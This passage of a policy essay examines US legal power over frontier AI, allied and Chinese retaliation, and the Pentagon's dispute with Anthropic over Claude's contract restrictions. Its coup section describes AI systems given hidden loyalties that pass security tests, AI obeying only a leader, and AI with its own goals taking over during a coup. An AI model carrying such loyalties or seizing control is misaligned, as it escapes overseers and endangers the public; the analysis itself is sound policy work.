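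China has shown that retaliation can work. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in products from electric motors to chipmaking machines. Shortages soon forced Ford to pause production at a Chicago factory. In May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, but lifted the restrictions in July after the two governments agreed that rare earth exports would resume.

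China went further in October 2025 with its own version of the foreign direct product rule. The commerce ministry's Announcement No. 61 required a Chinese licence for certain foreign-made goods if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value, or if their makers had used Chinese rare earth technology. For a €1 million German machine, the threshold would have been €1,000 of such material, compared with €250,000 of controlled parts under the usual American rule. China planned to review applications connected with the most advanced chips case by case.

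The following month, China suspended the October controls and the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule. This is the clearest case of a foreign government making the United States suspend an export control already in force. The United States did not repeal the rule, however, and it kept its main chip controls.

Such retaliation also becomes less effective with use. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, an American rare earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China will keep much of its leverage in the meantime. Europe controls no comparable material so completely, and China's restrictions threatened both European and American manufacturers.

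### Laws against obeying American orders

A government can also forbid companies from complying with foreign law. The EU's 1996 blocking statute does this for the foreign laws listed in its annex, including US sanctions on Iran and Cuba. The EU Data Act restricts when providers can hand over non-personal data to foreign authorities. Propp judges that neither law has been particularly effective.

In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The bank paid about €2,000 a month for phone and internet services, while Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the EU's blocking statute applied even though no American official had ordered the disconnection. But it said German judges had to consider whether forcing Telekom to continue would cause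 it disproportionate losses.

An American cloud company would be under even more pressure, because its home government could prosecute its executives. A blocking law could make the company pay damages to a German hospital, but the damages would probably be smaller than the American penalties. The law would be more useful against a European company that was merely being cautious, such as a bank that closed an account without any legal need to.

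China has made stronger threats. After BIS warned companies against using Huawei's chips in May 2025, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped enforce the warning could be breaking Chinese law. This puts a company that does business in both countries at risk whichever government it obeys. It may respond by leaving one market, which does not help its customers there.

### Limits the United States might accept

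Chavez proposes rules for how the US government should use its powers against allies and trusted partners. The government would cut them off only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, diverting technology, stealing model weights or committing a serious security breach. It would normally name its legal authority, give notice and allow time to fix the problem. It would try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service, and would keep essential public services running even during a full cut-off.

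A restriction on a whole model would have to be the narrowest one that addressed the concern. Prosecutors seeking data from a foreign public body or critical operator would request it from that organization directly or through its government, instead of from the cloud provider.

In return, partners would have to keep reciprocal security commitments. The protection would cover health care, critical infrastructure and similar systems, so it might not have covered the email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. It would have covered the Frankfurt hospital during the June shutdown, since Commerce gave no notice and restricted every foreigner at once. But Chavez would allow faster action in an emergency, and officials believed they were facing one. The protection's effectiveness would depend heavily on how narrowly Congress defined an emergency and whether anyone outside the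 executive branch could review the judgment that one existed.

The United States has accepted similar limits before. Until 2000 it deliberately reduced the accuracy of the civilian signal from GPS, its satellite navigation system. In 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do this. The promise was strong because a later president could not restore the capability to those satellites by order. Cloud services have no equivalent, because the power to cut customers off comes from statutes rather than from a feature that engineers can leave out.

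The limits on US access to data from SWIFT, the payment-messaging network, are a closer precedent. The *New York Times* revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was secretly obtaining European payment records. SWIFT later stopped keeping US copies of messages between European banks, so the Treasury needed European cooperation to get them. The European Parliament rejected an interim agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one that July, under which the EU's police agency checks each American request. The United States accepted oversight after it could no longer get the data without European help. This suggests that European ownership and binding American promises can support each other.

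Chavez wants Congress to eventually write the limits into law. He also argues that binding assurances would give the European Commission grounds to approve American providers under CADA. CADA's current text makes that difficult, because even a country with carefully limited sanctions powers would still have "measures in place" to disrupt a service. For Chavez's proposal to work, the EU would have to change that condition, and Congress would have to restrict discretion that presidents of both parties have used.

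## Whether this reach would help a president concentrate power

Foreign customers have the most obvious reason to want limits on these powers, but some scholars worry about Americans too. A president who could decide who gets the most capable AI, and on what terms, might use it to escape the control of Congress, the courts and voters. The argument has four steps:

1. Most frontier AI is under US jurisdiction.
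2. The executive branch can use several legal powers over it quickly, without asking Congress or a judge.
3. Denying AI to some people, watching how others use it and setting conditions for the rest would help someone gather unchecked power.
4. The US executive is therefore the actor to worry about most.

The American shares of models and computing power support the claim about jurisdiction, and the June 2026 order showed how fast officials can act. The rest of the argument is weaker. Most of these powers target foreigners, but a president trying to escape domestic checks would need power over Americans. These powers also let officials forbid a company to supply a model, but not force it to build one.

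### How AI could make a coup easier

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow illegal orders and officials have to keep working for the new rulers, and enough refusals can stop it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would weaken this protection in three ways:

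- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- People who build AI systems could give them hidden loyalties that pass security tests and take effect only once an army or government depends on the systems.
- A few officials or executives could keep for themselves AI that far surpasses humans at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

The legal powers over exports and sanctions matter most for exclusive access, because they let officials decide who is denied access. The June list of partners approved for Claude Mythos 5 was a mild example. It was far from exclusive access, since it had more than 100 names and Anthropic still ran the model. Hidden loyalties require help from someone who can tamper with the system, and replacing officials with obedient AI depends on what software the government buys and how officials use it.

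*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) is mainly about government use of AI. Rozenshtein argues that the real constraint on presidents has been practical, because nobody can supervise nearly 3 million federal employees. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's wishes. He reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting office, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email. Meta could not have refused, because Llama's weights are public.

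Rozenshtein thinks this kind of control needs only technology that exists now or will within a few years, which makes his warning more immediate than Forethought's. Any government could do the same with a downloaded model, so the share of frontier models under US jurisdiction matters little here. It matters more in Forethought's scenarios, where a small group needs AI that is better than anyone else's.

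### Most of the powers point abroad

Suppose a president wanted to punish an American newspaper that uses an American model for its research. BIS could not simply order the developer to stop serving the paper, because supplying an American customer in the United States is not an export. The Treasury could use IEEPA only if a foreign party had an interest in the property or dealings it blocked. Prosecutors would normally need a warrant to get the journalists' prompts. Intelligence agencies cannot target Americans under Section 702, although officials can search without a warrant for Americans' messages in what they have already collected.

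The president could still reach the newspaper indirectly. American users lost access to Fable in June because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. A developer that needs export licences or government contracts might also drop a customer after a private hint, and courts would have no order to review. This is the most plausible way a president could use control over foreign sales to gain power at home.

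Such pressure works by threatening a company with losses. It can delay a release or persuade a developer to share a model early, but it does not give the president engineers who will train a model to obey him. He would need a company willing to do that, or a law that could compel one to.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to such a law. It lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise federal contracts for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. The government used the allocation power in the Korean War to ration metals such as aluminium and copper, but has barely used it since.

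On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The company's Pentagon contract barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth wanted every military AI contract to allow "any lawful use". *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) shows that the government's legal position depends on what it demands.

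| Demand | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Serve the military before other customers | Well established |
| Supply Claude without the contract's restrictions | Contested, but the Act's broad wording somewhat favours the government |
| Retrain Claude to remove its safeguards | Much weaker |
| Report on training and safety tests | President Biden required this in 2023 under a separate part of the Act |

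The government could argue that an order without the contract restrictions is for the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sells no unrestricted version, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Forcing Anthropic to make one might also violate its freedom of speech, if courts treat training choices as expression.

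The power to order retraining is the one a would-be autocrat would most need, and it has the weakest legal basis. But a company that defied an order would risk criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency ruling to block the order. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour.

Anthropic kept its restrictions, and by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat, as Lawfare reported. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim also objected. Warren said that Congress had not passed the Act to let officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

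Congress has more control over this Act than over export controls, because most of the Act's powers expire unless renewed. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that they lapsed in October and November 2025. A stopgap funding law now keeps them in force until 11 December 2026, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A pending bill would extend them for five years and change some of the terms, and Congress could use it to specify whether the Act covers retraining an AI model.

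### The "supply chain risk" designation

The administration then used its power as a customer. On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth announced they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the Pentagon ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic under an older procurement law.

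Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under the older law, which covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

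On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. That Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also rejected the claim of retaliation.

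Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes that the government "only had to win once". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

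The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could weaken a safeguard against coups. Forethought recommends that developers set and enforce rules against misuse of their models. One way to do this is to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could treat such a refusal as a supply chain risk if it judged that the refusal might block work it considered lawful and necessary. A developer that wanted military contracts would then have a reason to leave out the safeguard.

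However, the designation does not let the Pentagon take over Anthropic or alter Claude. It applies to the Pentagon's own work, not to the whole federal government or to private customers. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the dispute, but its sales were running at about $65 billion a year by October. A smaller developer, or one that depended on military contracts, might have given in.

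### One willing lab or all of them

Competition between American developers makes it easier for a president to find a lab that will cooperate. By the time Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, other leading companies had reportedly accepted them for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. A president who wants a capable model for his own use needs only one supplier, and rivals have a commercial reason to take a contract that another company turns down.

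Competition among AI companies would make it harder for a president to deny AI to everyone else. He would have to stop Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI from serving his opponents, and each has its own executives, investors and lawyers. Rival models also offer some protection against hidden loyalties, because officials can use one company's system to check another's. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

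This protection works only while the companies remain close in ability. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes two American companies that trail the leader by only a month. If one developer pulled years ahead, a president would need to win over or control only that company.

Having all these companies in one country reduces the protection but does not remove it. The same president can threaten every developer, whereas a British or French frontier lab would answer to a different government. But American companies can sue in American courts, as Anthropic did, and their customers can complain to Congress. The president's opponents could also download Chinese open-weight models, unless he persuaded Congress to ban them or found an existing law that let him do so.

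### The missing foreign check

The June order showed that the United States can cut off allied citizens' access to American AI without their governments' consent. Those governments have never had a veto over how a president treats Americans, but they can criticise him, withhold cooperation or restrict trade. Dependence on American AI makes each of these riskier. For example, a prime minister whose country's hospitals depend on American models has a reason to stay quiet about a disputed US election. After the June order, allied leaders mostly sought access for themselves, and Chavez interprets later requests from EU officials as acceptance of "managed dependence".

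Eighteen days is too short to show how allies would respond to a serious abuse of power. European leaders also did more than ask for exemptions, since Europe was working on its own cloud law at the time. China's use of rare earths shows that foreign retaliation can work, but China has little interest in defending American elections.

### China's smaller share and firmer command

The US government has jurisdiction over far more AI than the Chinese government does, but less control over the companies. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that the Chinese Communist Party is "in command" of its technology sector, though companies' interests sometimes differ from the state's. He does not see the relationship as settled in the United States, where Anthropic refused the Pentagon, sued it twice and won once. A Chinese developer that publicly refused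 the army would have no independent court to protect it.

Whether China is the greater danger depends on who is at risk. China's leaders already rule without competitive elections, so AI could help them tighten their control at home, but they have fewer checks to remove. An American president faces more checks, and a president who escaped them would control a country with most of the world's AI computing power. China's smaller share currently limits what it could do to people in other countries.

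Some supporters of export controls want frontier AI labs and computing power to stay concentrated under US jurisdiction. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because authoritarian governments could use AI for repression on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* calls export controls the only US tool that can slow China's AI development and says they helped create a seven-month lead.

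By December 2026 the US lead over China was at most about three months on one index, so the export controls have limited China's supply of chips much more than the quality of its models. The controls may still matter a great deal if large-scale uses of AI, such as surveillance or war, depend more on the number of chips than on having the best model.

This argument supports controls on chips going to China, but it does not justify letting officials cut off every foreigner's access to a model by private letter or punish an American company for its contract terms. Congress could restrict those powers and keep the chip controls.

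### Companies as the greater danger

Developers have operational control that presidents lack, because their staff train the models, write the rules the models follow and decide who uses the strongest versions first. Segal notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. He suggests that companies could cut weaker countries off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation, without any order from the US government.

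Hidden loyalties are mainly a risk from company insiders. The AI Futures Project has published a scenario in which the head of an AI company seizes power, and a reader asked in a comment for a version with the US president instead. A president cannot train a model himself but controls an army and police, which a chief executive lacks, and the government could arrest the executive if it discovered his plot in time. Together they would have everything Forethought warns about, so a close private alliance between them may be more dangerous than an open conflict like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

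Anyone who attempted such a coup might also lose control of it. A reply to *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, with few humans to supervise them. If the systems had goals of their own, the attempt could give them a chance to take over.

### The safety case for concentration

If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a large advantage of having most of it in one country is that one legislature could regulate nearly all the leading developers. A treaty to limit training would also need few parties, since the United States and China account for almost all the known training compute of notable models. If ten countries had equally strong labs, any one of them could undermine the treaty by refusing to join.

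A general pause on AI development would probably need a new statute. Export controls can stop a developer from sending a model abroad, but they do not let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stop American engineers from training one in the United States. If only American companies paused, Chinese developers who were three months behind could catch up in about three months, assuming they kept their pace without stronger American models to learn from.

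Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such a law. Rozenshtein reports that he wants the government to be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That would increase the government's formal power over AI, but it could make abuse harder than it is now, because officials would have to apply a published standard to every developer and a court could check whether they had. Just Security warned in June that without broader safety rules, Commerce might have no option but to issue private orders to individual companies.

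A safety law would not be enough to check a president who could ignore it or appoint the assessors. Its effectiveness would depend on independent assessors, quick judicial review and a requirement to tell Congress about each decision.

### What evidence would favour each view

The California ruling is evidence for the worry that this reach would help a president concentrate power, because the court found that officials had punished a developer for its speech. The D.C. Circuit weakened that evidence when it rejected the same complaint, and Anthropic's continued refusal shows that a developer has so far been able to resist the pressure.

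| View | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A president is the greatest danger | Officials give licences and contracts to loyal companies, developers remove safeguards under pressure, and courts allow it |
| China is the greater danger | Chinese developers take the lead or gain much more computing power, and the party directs their models towards coercion abroad |
| Companies are the greater danger | Auditors find hidden loyalties, or executives secretly keep much stronger models for their own use |
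| Concentration helps safety | Congress sets public standards, and officials apply them equally to friendly and critical companies |
| Export controls keep AI from worse hands | The American lead widens after tighter controls and shrinks after looser ones |

Much of this evidence would be hard to see. BIS does not publish its letters to companies, outsiders rarely learn why a developer changed its safeguards, and a hidden loyalty is designed to be hard to detect. Public lawsuits are easier to follow, but they reveal only cases where a company resisted.
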